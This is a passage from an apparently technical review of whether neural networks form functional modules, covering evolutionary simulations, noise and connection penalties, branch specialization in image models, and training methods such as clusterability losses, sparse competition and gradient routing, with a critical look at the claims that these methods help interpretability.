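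The effect doesn't always appear, however. In *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, modular goals led to modules when mutations multiplied connections by random numbers, but not when mutations added random numbers to them. A connection of 0.01 stays close to zero when multiplied by 1.5, but adding 0.5 makes it strong. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, also adds a correction to each weight, although the corrections aren't random. In the gene-network model of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, alternating targets never produced modularity, even when only half the genes were involved.

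Modules may appear even when goals don't change. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, found that modules evolved when a gene network had to produce new patterns of activity while keeping its old ones. This is closer to what a language model does, since it has to handle code and poetry with the same weights.

### A cost on connections

Biological connections take material, space and energy. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested whether pressure to reduce these demands could produce modules on its own. Networks evolved on the eight-pixel task with the fixed goal of reporting whether both halves contain an object. In 50 runs, selection considered only accuracy. In another 50, it also favoured networks with a smaller total of squared connection lengths, but considered this total only a quarter of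 the time so that accuracy mattered more. Each run lasted 25,000 generations.

| Result | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity score $Q$ | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right pixels in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one unit that solves each half perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
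| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

The adaptation times come from additional runs in which the networks had already reached perfect accuracy on the first goal, so the modular networks didn't adapt faster just because they started out better.

In a separate search, Clune and colleagues looked for the most accurate network at each combination of connection cost and modularity, and found perfect networks at both low and high modularity. Selecting for accuracy alone therefore doesn't favor modular networks. But the accurate networks with the lowest connection costs were modular, so selecting for low cost as well pushes evolution towards modularity. Without selection for low cost, networks became neither sparser nor modular, even when mutations removed connections ten times as often as they added them.

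The separation of left from right does not seem to result only from the distance between those pixels, even though the cost depended on connection length. Results were similar when the cost was based on the number of connections instead of their length, and the median $Q$ was still 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the positions of the pixels.

In another control, Clune and colleagues gave networks a task that can't be divided. They had to report whether any four of the eight pixels were on. Penalizing connections still raised $Q$, though less than on the divisible task, so a higher $Q$ can reflect clusters that have no separate jobs to do. The units that each solved one half of the divisible task are better evidence for functional modules, but they show only what units respond to. The experiment didn't test the effect of removing them.

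*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) describes related simulations in which a connection cost also led networks to arrange their modules in a hierarchy. Without the cost, no hierarchy evolved, even when the task was hierarchical.

The evidence is less consistent for networks that learn than for networks that evolve. Clune and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which a preference for short connections made a learning network more modular, and a later study that failed to replicate this with other learning algorithms. Béna and Goodman note that more recent networks with a penalty on connection length did become modular, but only with an additional regularization or optimization technique. Pruning, a cruder way to limit connections, also had mixed effects on image classifiers.

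### Noise that grows with activity

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained a network with gradient descent, which makes their experiments more relevant to ordinary training. The network had four inputs, three hidden layers of 32 units and four outputs. Each output had to match a different random function of one input, so the ideal solution is four separate channels. But the network could also mix the inputs in early layers and unmix them later, and there are far more ways to do that. Without noise, training produced a mixed solution.

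They then added random noise to each unit's activity $h$, with variance

$$\langle \eta^2 \rangle = \sigma^2 |h|^\alpha$$

When $\alpha = 0$, every unit gets the same amount of noise. When $\alpha = 1$, the variance of the noise is proportional to the unit's activity, as it roughly is in real neurons, whose firing often follows Poisson statistics. When $\alpha = 2$, the standard deviation is proportional to activity. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a unit whose activity is 4 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 in the three cases. The network formed four clear clusters, one per function, when $\alpha$ was 1 or 2, but not when it was 0.

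#### From noise to a penalty

To find out why, Qian and colleagues calculated how much error the noise adds in a network with one hidden layer:

1. The noise $\eta_k$ in hidden unit $k$ reaches output $j$ multiplied by the weight $W_{jk}$.
2. The noise in different units is independent and averages zero, so when we square the error at an output, the products of different units' noise vanish on average. Only the squares $W_{jk}^2 \eta_k^2$ remain.
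3. Replacing $\eta_k^2$ with its average and summing over all units and outputs gives the expected extra error:

$$\Delta L = \sigma^2 \sum_{j,k} W_{jk}^2 \, |h_k|^\alpha$$

In a deep network, noise from one layer passes through all the later ones, which makes the exact calculation intractable. Qian and colleagues instead summed this expression over every pair of neighbouring layers. They used the sum as a penalty in the loss function in place of injected noise, and this also led to modular networks. The penalty is high when a very active unit has strong outgoing weights.

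With $\alpha = 0$, the formula no longer depends on activity and reduces to the $L_2$ penalty, also called weight decay. Suppose a network with two hidden units must copy $x$ and $y$ to its outputs. It can give each number its own unit, or it can mix them by storing $(x+y)/\sqrt2$ in one unit and $(x-y)/\sqrt2$ in the other. In the mixed solution, each output recovers its number using two weights of size $1/\sqrt2$. The squared outgoing weights add up to 2 in both solutions, so weight decay does not favor separation.

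With $\alpha = 1$, which solution has the lower penalty depends on the data. If $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 0, the penalty is 1 for the separate solution and about 1.41 for the mixed one. If both are 1, it is 2 for the separate solution and about 1.41 for the mixed one. The separate solution therefore has the lower penalty when the inputs are seldom active together. This fits Qian and colleagues' result that a network without nonlinear units became modular under Poisson-like noise when only one input was active at a time. With $\alpha = 2$, the penalty is always $x^2 + y^2$ for both solutions, and their linear network stayed mixed.

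The derivation is only approximate for nonlinear networks, so the evidence for them is mainly experimental. The experiments used a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and shrinks negative ones to a tenth. The same penalty produced less modular networks with tanh or sigmoid units, which level off at high inputs. This fits Saha and colleagues' finding that tanh units divided less cleanly than softplus units.

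The derivation also offers a possible explanation for why dropout made image classifiers more clusterable. Switching a unit off with probability $p$ adds noise whose average square is $ph^2$, the same scaling as $\alpha = 2$, and a dropout rate of 5 per cent did make Qian and colleagues' networks modular. Lange and colleagues had instead suggested that dropout fills the clusters with near-copies of the same unit. Both effects could be real. In a network that learns four unrelated functions, the clusters clearly separate those functions, but a digit classifier's task has no such obvious division, so redundancy may explain more of its clusters.

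Qian and colleagues also tested tasks that require some mixing. They rotated two of the four inputs into each other before applying the curves, or did the same to two of the outputs afterwards. With the penalty, the network mixed the affected channels in the first layer when the inputs were rotated and in the last layer when the outputs were, and kept four separate channels everywhere else. The penalty can therefore produce a division that isn't visible in the raw inputs. Stronger noise made the networks more modular but less accurate.

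#### Modules and small amounts of data

Even with the penalty, a network needed a lot of data to find the modules, and the amount grew exponentially with the number of separate functions. To learn that an output does not depend on an input, a network has to compare examples that lie close together. If this requires dividing the range of each input into ten intervals, two inputs give 100 cells and four give 10,000, and each cell needs several examples. Someone who knew in advance that the functions were separate could learn each from a few dozen examples.

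Networks that are modular from the start generalize well from partial data. Qian and colleagues built one with a separate block of units for each of two inputs, followed by layers that combine the blocks. They trained it on a bell-shaped function over a disc, using only the two quarters where $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign. Its error on the other two quarters was almost as low as on the training data, whereas fully connected networks did much worse there. The training data covered the full range of each input, so only the combinations were new. In two or three of 20 runs, however, the modular network fitted the training quarters but failed on the others.

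These networks used ordinary weight decay, so the experiment shows the benefit of built-in modules. It doesn't show that networks whose modules emerged from the penalty generalize as far. Qian and colleagues did show that penalized networks with enough training data to become modular withstand noise better than networks with weight decay.

### Few links and few units

Béna and Goodman asked when their pairs of sparsely linked modules would divide the work. Each module received one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could therefore recognize its own digit and send the other module only one bit, indicating whether the digit was odd or even.

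Béna and Goodman (2021) used modules of 100 units, with 10,000 possible connections in each direction. Two of their three measures of specialization began to rise only when fewer than about 100 of those connections existed. A hundred connections can carry far more than one bit, and the networks apparently used the extra capacity to share more information than they needed to.

In their later experiments, the modules didn't specialize when the two digits tended to be the same, because knowing one digit gave much of the information about the other. Specialization was stronger when the modules had to recognize letters from two different sets, so that learning one set helped less with the other.

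Limited resources also encouraged specialization, but which limit mattered depended on the wiring. When each module received only its own digit, the number of connections between modules had the largest effect. When both modules received both digits, specialization depended mainly on the number of units in a module, and appeared when a single module was too small to recognize both. Modules also specialized more when they shared an output. When each had its own output and the more confident module's output was used as the answer, one module often came to supply the answers and learned to recognize both digits. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), by contrast, competition between groups of neurons for inputs encouraged specialization.

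Béna and Goodman found that specialization could change while a network processed a single pair of digits. In densely linked modules, it collapsed as soon as the modules began to communicate. When one digit appeared before the other, both modules initially specialized in the earlier one. An ablation or activity measurement may therefore give a different result one step later.

### Layers split into branches

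Designers of some image networks split layers into branches that process the image in parallel, without exchanging information, and then rejoin. Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues split AlexNet (2012) this way so that they could train it on two graphics processors. In the first layer, detectors of black-and-white edges and stripes formed in one branch, and detectors of broad colour patches in the other.

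Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, report that this division returns when one retrains AlexNet, uses other architectures that split at the start, or trains on photographs of places instead of objects. They suggest that a feedback loop produces it. Suppose one branch starts with slightly more colour detectors by chance. Later units in that branch can use these detectors, but units in the other branch can't. Those later units make additional colour detectors more useful in that branch than in the other, so training increases the imbalance.

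They also found specialized branches in InceptionV1, which has nine blocks of four branches each. In one layer, all nine units that distinguish colour from black and white were in a branch with 32 of the layer's 256 units. If units were assigned to branches at random, the chance of this would be about $(1/8)^9$, or less than one in 100 million. In the next layer, the corresponding branch held all 30 curve-related units. These odds overstate the evidence somewhat if the researchers chose the categories after looking at the branches, but that alone could hardly explain such extreme numbers.

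Those branches also use larger filters than their neighbours, and larger filters might be better suited to detecting curves or colour contrasts. Voss and colleagues reply that the two layers contain similar features and their branches use the same filter size. Yet one branch specializes in colour and the other in curves, a difference that filter size alone doesn't predict.

The same division may exist in weaker form without branches. Voss and colleagues analysed the sizes of the weights between the first two, unbranched layers of InceptionV1. The main pattern in the connections separated colour from black and white, and the second seemed to separate fine detail from coarse. When they trained a network with four branches in its first layer, the branches divided by both colour and level of detail. Splitting a layer into branches may therefore mostly sharpen a division that training on images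 already tends to produce.

Later work extends the pattern but adds little evidence about function. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) found specialized branches in InceptionV1's later layers. It used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite mixed activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022) describes image-generating networks whose branches separate features of animals such as fur and whiskers. Both studies describe what the branches respond to or produce, but neither shows that removing a branch would harm only one ability.

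### Does next-word prediction meet the conditions?

Across these experiments, modules with separate jobs appeared when the task divided into parts and some pressure worked against unnecessary connections. The controls suggest that neither condition is enough alone. Clune and colleagues' networks without a penalty on connections, and Qian and colleagues' without noise, had tasks that divided perfectly but still mixed the parts together. Networks with a connection penalty but an indivisible task formed clusters that had no separate jobs to do, and Béna and Goodman's modules didn't specialize on closely related digits however few links they had. The pressure can be indirect, as when unnecessary connections slow adaptation to changing goals or carry errors caused by noise.

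It isn't clear how far next-word prediction divides into separate subtasks. To continue "The enzyme breaks down the", a model has to use grammar to predict a noun and biology to predict which one, and both have to influence the same prediction. Every ability also takes words as input and produces words as output, and sharing inputs and outputs favoured shared weights in Csordás and colleagues' experiments. But a model rarely needs Python and French poetry in the same paragraph, and Han and colleagues' ablations suggest that language and formal reasoning do separate to some extent.

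The pressure against connections is just as doubtful. Weight decay, a standard part of language-model training, corresponds to the kind of noise that didn't produce modules. Dropout corresponds to a kind that did, but developers often leave it out when they train large models on vast amounts of text. A transformer's shared hidden state also makes connections easy to form. Voss and colleagues point out that blocks which add their outputs to a running sum can act like parallel branches and specialize, but a transformer's layers aren't cut off from each other the way AlexNet's branches are.

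A shortage of neurons could lead to either specialization or superposition. Béna and Goodman's small modules specialized when neither could do both tasks, but a shortage can also lead to superposition, where features share neurons, if those features are seldom active together. This is true of much of what a language model has to represent, so superposition may be more likely unless noise makes sharing neurons hurt performance.

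## Can training force a network into modules, and does that make it easier to interpret?

Noise and penalties on connections produce modules indirectly. Researchers can also choose what modules should look like and train for them directly, by adding a term to the loss, changing the starting weights or controlling which units learn from which examples. Training usually improves any score it optimizes, so a better modularity score is weak evidence that the modules are useful. Measurements that weren't part of the training, such as what a network can still do without one of its modules, are stronger evidence.

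### Penalizing an eigenvalue

Filan and colleagues tried to lower the n-cut, their measure of how much weight crosses between clusters, during training. Gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly, but the n-cut jumps when a neuron moves from one cluster to another. They therefore penalized the small eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian, the matrix that spectral clustering uses.

To see why this should work, give every neuron $i$ a number $u_i$ and compute

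$$\frac{\sum_{i<j} A_{ij}(u_i-u_j)^2}{\sum_i d_i u_i^2}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the line between two neurons and $d_i$ is a neuron's degree. The second-smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_2$, is the lowest value this ratio can take if the numbers, weighted by degree, average zero. That condition rules out giving every neuron the same number. When $\lambda_2$ is small, the numbers differ across the network but hardly differ between strongly connected neurons. If we line the neurons up by their numbers, there must be a point along the line where little weight crosses. The Cheeger inequalities make this precise. Let $h$ be the smallest share of its weight that the smaller of two groups can send to the other. Then

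$$\frac{\lambda_2}{2} \le h \le \sqrt{2\lambda_2}$$

In the earlier four-neuron network, with weights of 3 inside the clusters and 1 between them, $\lambda_2$ is 0.5 and $h$ is 0.25. The upper bound on $h$ is 1, which is too high to be informative. Reducing the crossing weights to 0.1 lowers $\lambda_2$ to about 0.065. The bound then guarantees a division with $h$ below 0.36, and the true value is 0.03. The bound is loose, but it tightens as the eigenvalue approaches zero. Similarly, for more than two groups, a low $k$-th eigenvalue implies a good division into $k$ groups.

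Gradient descent also needs to know how each weight affects the eigenvalue. If we scale the eigenvector so that $\sum_i d_i u_i^2 = 1$, strengthening the line between neurons $i$ and $j$ changes the eigenvalue at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \lambda}{\partial A_{ij}} = (u_i-u_j)^2 - \lambda\,(u_i^2+u_j^2)$$

In the original four-neuron network, the rate is 3/16 for each crossing line and −1/16 for each line inside a cluster. The penalty therefore weakens the crossing lines three times as fast as it strengthens those inside a cluster.

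Filan and colleagues tested the penalty on MLPs with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on MNIST digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. They kept the networks small because computing eigenvalues was slow, mostly because of a coding problem they found later. They trained ten networks with a penalty on the second, third and fourth eigenvalues and ten without it. The table shows the average share of weight that leaves a cluster when each network is divided into 12 clusters.

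| Penalty | Pruned | Weight leaving, trained | Weight leaving, shuffled | Passed the shuffle test | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 84% | 84% | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Yes | No | 74% | 68% | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| No | Yes | 59% | 62% | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 46% | 53% | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Filan and colleagues conclude that the penalty makes networks more clusterable, both in absolute terms and relative to their shuffled copies, with little loss of accuracy. Only the pruned networks support the claim about shuffled copies. Without pruning, the penalty made the weights so uneven in size that the shuffled copies were easier to divide than the trained networks. With pruning, the error rate rose from 6.6 to 10.4 per cent, which isn't a small loss of accuracy.

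### Starting with clusters

Filan and colleagues' second method changes only the starting weights. After ordinary random initialization, they gave each hidden neuron one of $c$ tags at random. They multiplied weights between neurons with different tags by a number $\beta$ below 1, and weights between neurons with the same tag by $1+(1-\beta)(c-1)$, which leaves the average size of a weight unchanged. With ten tags and $\beta = 0.6$, the factors are 0.6 and 4.6. About a tenth of the connections join neurons with the same tag, and after scaling these account for 46 per cent of the total absolute weight.

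This worked better than the penalty and changed test accuracy by 0.1 points or less. All 20 MLPs trained this way on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, pruned and unpruned, were more clusterable than all their shuffled versions. In pruned MNIST networks, 48 per cent of a typical cluster's connection weight went to neurons outside it, compared with 74 per cent after ordinary initialization. For Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 52 and 72 per cent.

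However, the clusters existed before training, so some of the final structure may be left over from the start. Pruning usually removes small weights first, which here would include many of the connections between tagged groups. The n-cut doesn't measure whether these groups learned to do separate jobs.

The method worked poorly on convolutional networks, for which Filan and colleagues used a milder $\beta$ of 0.8. The small networks narrowly passed the shuffle test before pruning but failed it afterwards, and none of the larger VGG networks passed.

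### Charging for distance

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, took their penalty from the cost of long connections in the brain. Their brain-inspired modular training places each neuron at a point in space and adds the length of each connection, multiplied by the size of its weight, to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|$$

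Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two neurons. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) summarizes the method as "L1 + Local + Swap". "L1" penalizes the absolute sizes of the weights, "Local" penalizes longer connections more, and "Swap" lets neurons exchange places during training.

Suppose a network has two inputs at heights 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons at the same heights, one unit to the right. Each input feeds the hidden neuron at the opposite height with a weight of 3. The diagonal connections are about 1.41 long, so the penalty, which sums each weight times its connection's length, is about 8.5. Swapping the hidden neurons, along with all their weights, makes the incoming connections horizontal and lowers their penalty to 6 without changing the function the network computes. Gradient descent would have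 to exchange the two neurons' roles gradually, which might mean passing through networks that do the task badly. This may be why penalties on connection length have needed extra techniques to make networks modular as they learn (see the previous section).

Liu and colleagues report modules that are visible by eye on many simple tasks. In networks that compute a formula, the layout shows how the formula is built from parts, and on algorithmic tasks it shows some of the mathematical structure. Part of this clarity comes from the swaps, which can untangle the picture without changing the computation. The untangled picture is easier to read but doesn't show that the network became more modular.

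The absolute values may matter as much as the distances. In the previous section's example, the weight decay penalty was the same whether $x$ and $y$ passed through separate hidden units or were mixed. But the absolute values of the outgoing weights add up to 2 for the separate solution and about 2.83 for the mixed one, so an L1 penalty pushes the network towards separation even without distances.

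Whether an L1 penalty produces clusters seems to depend on the task. Filan and colleagues trained MLPs with this penalty on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and all 20 failed the shuffle test. On a task with 512 polynomials built from a few shared products, all five pruned networks trained with the penalty passed. On average, 56 per cent of a cluster's weight connected to neurons outside it, compared with 71 per cent in the shuffled networks, but the test error was about eight times as high as without the penalty. Success on symbolic formulas may therefore not carry over to photographs or text.

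### Rewarding the weight inside clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, fix the clusters in advance and train the network to keep its connections inside them. This is the first 2025 version of the paper that earlier sections cite under its later title, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. For a layer with weights $W_{ij}$ from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, clusterability is

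$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2 \, \mathbb{I}_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

where $\mathbb{I}_{ij}$ is 1 if the two neurons are in the same cluster and 0 otherwise. Training then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} - \lambda \sum_{u} C_u$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, the sum runs over the layers that should become modular, and $\lambda$ was 20 or 40 in different descriptions of the experiments. The procedure has four steps:

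1. Optionally train the network in the ordinary way for a while. This made no difference, so they usually skipped it.
2. Cut each chosen layer into equal blocks of neighbouring neurons. Most experiments used four.
3. Add the clusterability term to the loss.
4. Train to the end.

The blocks are arbitrary groups of neurons. Golechha and colleagues also tried starting from clusters found by an algorithm, but the advantage disappeared during training. This makes sense in a new network, because hidden neurons in the same layer are interchangeable before they learn anything. In a pretrained language model, however, neurons already have different functions, and fine-tuning must move those functions between blocks or lose them.

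The loss greatly increases the clusterability $C$ of the weights. In the language model Pythia-70m, two passes through the fine-tuning text raised $C$ from 0.60 to 0.98 with two clusters, from 0.24 to 0.97 with four, and from 0.12 to 0.95 with eight. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition, in which sums wrap around at 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. It solved the task completely, with a clusterability of almost 1 in every component. Golechha and colleagues report no loss of performance on the models and tasks they studied. For GPT-2 small, they stopped when performance began to fall, and found that the input matrices of the feed-forward layers could become more modular than the output matrices in every layer but the first.

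These scores make the separation look cleaner than it is. The loss uses squared weights, so it pushes a weight between clusters toward zero less strongly as the weight shrinks, which tends to leave many small connections. If Pythia's weights were all one size inside the four clusters and all one smaller size between them, a score of 0.97 would still leave about a quarter of the absolute weight between clusters. Even a weak connection can determine what a unit does, as in the two-lamp network.

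Rescaling neurons can lower the n-cut without changing what a network computes, and it can also raise this score. Suppose a hidden neuron in the first cluster has an incoming weight of 1 from its own cluster and 0 from the other, while a neuron in the second cluster has a weight of 1 from each. The score is 2/3. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 raises the score to 0.99, though the second neuron still has equal weights from both clusters. Unlike Filan and colleagues' method, the four-step procedure has no safeguard against this. Nothing suggests that rescaling explains the results, and it would also affect the next layer's score, but the possibility is a reason to rely on tests of what the clusters do.

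### What the trained clusters do

Golechha and colleagues used two such tests. In one, they switched off all clusters but one to see whether the remaining cluster could work alone. In the other, they switched off only one cluster.

In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, clusters appeared to specialize. One cluster could recognize deer by itself, and removing it ruined the network's recognition of deer. The same was true of another cluster and trucks. A third handled ships and helped with airplanes and birds, which Golechha and colleagues tentatively attributed to a shared pointed front. The network classified over 95 per cent of each class correctly, which is implausible on new images for a network with one convolutional layer of 16 channels, so the figures probably describe images it had trained on. The clusters should be compared with blocks from an ordinary network divided in the same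 arbitrary way, because some of those blocks will also matter more for deer than for trucks.

Golechha and colleagues compared ordinary and modular versions of GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They took examples that the intact model got right and ran each of the four clusters alone. About 30 per cent of examples fell into category four, the highest, in the ordinary model, against about 1 per cent in the modular model, which had more in category one. In the main text, they interpret the category as the number of clusters an example needs, which would mean that one or two clusters are enough for most examples in the modular model.

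The paper's appendix instead defines an example's category as the number of clusters that fail on it when run alone. Three of the four clusters can therefore each handle a category-one example alone. By this definition, the modular model's clusters work alone more often because they are redundant. If they were specialized, a geography cluster should succeed on geography examples where the other three fail.

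Because the penalty restricts the feed-forward layers, fine-tuning might instead teach the model to depend less on those layers and more on attention. Any single cluster would then appear sufficient only because the model hardly needed the feed-forward layers. Switching off all four clusters at once would help to test this.

The claim about specialization was dropped in revision. A 2024 workshop version of the paper described "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits", and the first 2025 version added that modules specialize in different classes. The latest version, from July 2025, reports that clustered models form smaller circuits but show no more task specialization than ordinary ones. In its tests on chemistry questions, using a version of Gemma with about a billion parameters, the modular model did worse.

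*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* independently found a similar result when it applied the clusterability loss to a network that sorts photographs into 100 classes. It measured the mutual information between an image's class and its most active block. This is 0 if knowing the class doesn't help predict the block, and at most 1.39 with four blocks. The score was 0.049 with the loss and 0.036 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

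### Modules that compete for inputs

That paper's own method, sparse competition, leaves the weights free and makes blocks of neurons compete for inputs instead. It works as follows for each image:

1. Divide the layer's activations into $K$ blocks, and measure the energy of each block as the square root of its summed squared activations.
2. Convert the energies into probabilities with the softmax function.
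3. Set every block except the most active one to zero, and continue through the network.

This resembles a mixture-of-experts layer, except that no separate router scores the blocks. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(q_i) - H(\bar q)\right)$$

where $q_i$ is the list of probabilities for image $i$, $\bar q$ is their average over a batch of $B$ images, and $H$ is entropy, which is low when one probability dominates. The first entropy term rewards a confident choice for each image. The second rewards spreading different images across blocks, since otherwise one block could win every time and receive all the training.

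Suppose there are two blocks and two images, and for each image the winning block has an energy of 3 and the loser 1. The probabilities for each image are then 0.88 and 0.12, with an entropy of 0.37. If the same block wins both times, the average of the probabilities over the two images has the same entropy, and the bracket is 0. If each block wins once, the average is 0.5 for both blocks, with an entropy of 0.69, and the bracket falls to −0.33. The loss therefore favours dividing the images between blocks, but doesn't specify which block gets which images. The class labels are used only in the task loss.

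The main experiments used a small convolutional network with three fully connected layers of 512 neurons. On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 classes of photographs, sparse competition in the second of these layers raised the mutual information from 0.036 to 0.649. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a block about three times as often as expected by chance. Accuracy was 57.8 per cent with sparse competition, 57.7 with the clusterability loss and 58.8 for an ordinary network. The clusterability loss is criticised in the paper's introduction for damaging accuracy, but both methods lowered it by about one percentage point here. Neither method lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100.

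With 16 blocks instead of four, accuracy fell only to 56.8 per cent with sparse competition, but to 51.0 per cent with a learned router. The blocks also became more specific as their number grew. In separately trained networks with four and eight blocks, 28 per cent of the class pairs that shared a block in the four-block network also shared one in the eight-block network, twice the chance rate.

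#### Working alone and working together

The most useful comparison for the third step is with a control version in which the researchers kept the same loss but let all blocks stay active during training. The blocks still came to prefer different classes. But when the researchers kept only the most active block for each image, the network did badly, because the blocks had learned to depend on one another. The blocks in two networks can therefore respond to classes in similarly specialized ways even if only one network's blocks can work alone.

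Networks trained with one active block also lost accuracy when all four blocks were switched back on. Accuracy fell from 58.1 to 53.5 per cent when only the second fully connected layer had blocks, and from 59.4 to 36.2 per cent when both the second and third did.

Even here, each block is independent only within its layer, because the blocks share the earlier convolutional layers and the final classifier. Dividing the first fully connected layer reduced accuracy more than dividing later ones (1.6 points according to the paper's table, 3.0 according to its text), which fits the tendency of networks to share early processing.

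The researchers also assigned each class to the block it used most and removed the blocks one at a time. The table shows the average accuracy loss in percentage points for one trained network per method.

| Method | Layer | Loss on the block's own classes | Loss on other classes | Most classes assigned to one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Second | 32.2 | 21.6 | 39 |
| Ordinary training | Third | 19.9 | 13.1 | 45 |
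| Clusterability loss | Second | 37.4 | 15.5 | 69 |
| Clusterability loss | Third | 24.5 | 10.6 | 86 |
| Sparse competition | Second | 22.4 | 11.4 | 28 |
| Sparse competition | Third | 27.3 | 9.2 | 28 |

In the second layer, sparse competition made the class a far better predictor of which block responded, but removing a block was hardly more selective. The gap between a block's own classes and the others was 11.0 points, compared with 10.6 under ordinary training. In the third layer, the gap widened from 6.8 to 18.2 points. The clusterability loss also produced wide gaps, but most of the classes belonged to one block, so the work was barely divided.

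The method also kept accuracy within a percentage point of ordinary training on two more standard image models, ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny, and sometimes slightly improved it. Mutual information rose above 1 on both.

### Choosing where a network learns

None of these methods specifies which module will do which job. In *Gradient routing* (2024), Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced a method of the same name that lets the developer decide. Golechha and colleagues describe it as hard-coding what each part of the network specializes in, and say one benefit is that a user can later remove a chosen ability.

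In ordinary training, every example can adjust every weight. Gradient routing multiplies each adjustment by a mask $m(x)$ that depends on the example $x$:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta \; m(x) \odot \nabla_W \mathcal{L}(x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the training step, $\nabla_W \mathcal{L}(x)$ is the gradient for that example, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Where the mask is 0, the example does not change the weight. A developer who wants knowledge of chemistry in one place would label some texts as chemistry and use them to update only the chosen weights. The mask affects only learning, so the whole network can still take part in every prediction, whereas sparse competition also switches off unselected blocks during prediction.

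The labels give more control, but they don't settle where shared skills end up. Consider a model with two weights, $u$ and $v$, that predicts well when $u + v = 1$. Chemistry texts adjust only $u$, cookery texts adjust only $v$, and both need the same skill. The outcome depends on the order of training:

- If chemistry comes first, $u$ grows to 1. The model then makes no mistakes on cookery, so $v$ stays at 0, and removing $u$ ruins both subjects.
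- If cookery comes first, $v$ grows to 1, and removing $u$ changes nothing.
- If the two alternate evenly, each weight ends near 0.5, and removing $u$ damages both subjects.

The mask controls which examples adjust a weight, but the network can still learn to rely on that weight when it processes other examples. Removing an ability cleanly therefore requires either that the knowledge behind it appear mainly in the labelled examples, or some way to stop the rest of the network from relying on the chosen region. Someone must also name the ability in advance, so the method suits a developer who wants to remove a dangerous skill better than a researcher who wants to find out what a model has learned.

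### Are modular networks easier to interpret?

The main quantitative evidence is circuit size. For each class in CIFAR-10, Golechha and colleagues used automatic pruning to remove every connection that the network didn't need to recognize that class. The remaining circuits had 61 per cent more parameters on average in the ordinary network than in the clustered one. The researchers found a similar effect on MNIST.

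A smaller circuit leaves less to examine, but it may be smaller simply because the network is sparser. With four clusters, about three-quarters of a layer's possible connections run between clusters, and the loss pushes their weights towards zero. Pruning can remove these connections for every class, whether or not the clusters perform different functions. The right comparison would be a network with equally many weak connections in random places. If its circuits were just as small, the benefit would come from sparsity rather than modules.

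Golechha and colleagues also argue that modularity reduces the number of features a layer can hold. Ignoring constants, splitting a layer of $n$ neurons into $k$ separate blocks reduces the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can fit from $e^{n}$ to $k\,e^{n/k}$. For 64 neurons in four blocks, the number falls from about $6 \times 10^{27}$ to about 36 million, so a sparse autoencoder would have far fewer directions to consider.

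This argument concerns what a layer could represent, and both numbers far exceed what a small network uses. It also relies on each feature staying in one block, but a later non-modular layer can combine blocks freely. If the network needed the lost directions, it would have to give up features or accuracy. Golechha and colleagues acknowledge that simplicity reduces expressive power, and leave training autoencoders on modular models to future work.

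In the modular addition experiment, the clustered transformer represents numbers with nearly the same pattern of sines and cosines that Neel Nanda and colleagues had found in an ordinary one, which suggests that both learned the same algorithm. Four separate clusters could make that algorithm quicker to find, as Golechha and colleagues argue. But researchers had already worked it out in a network without clusters, so this case doesn't show that modules reveal anything new.

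Circuit size and visible layouts are indirect measures of interpretability. A direct test would compare how well people, or an automated tool, could predict or repair a modular network and an ordinary one of equal accuracy. Sparse competition hasn't been tested this way either. It has been used to divide at most three layers, and complete circuits, meaning chains of modules across the whole depth of a network, remain a goal for later work.

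The evidence also weakens as the networks grow. The smaller circuits come from image networks with a few hundred hidden units, partly because the pruning procedure is too slow for larger ones. In language models with 70 to 124 million parameters, training separated the weights without producing specialists. The largest model tested was the Gemma with about a billion parameters, and its modular version did worse. According to IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, it is still an open question whether brain-inspired modular training can scale to large language models. The much larger language models that have separate parts are mixture-of-experts models, which get their divisions from the architecture.

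## Do mixture-of-experts routers follow tokens, grammar or topics?

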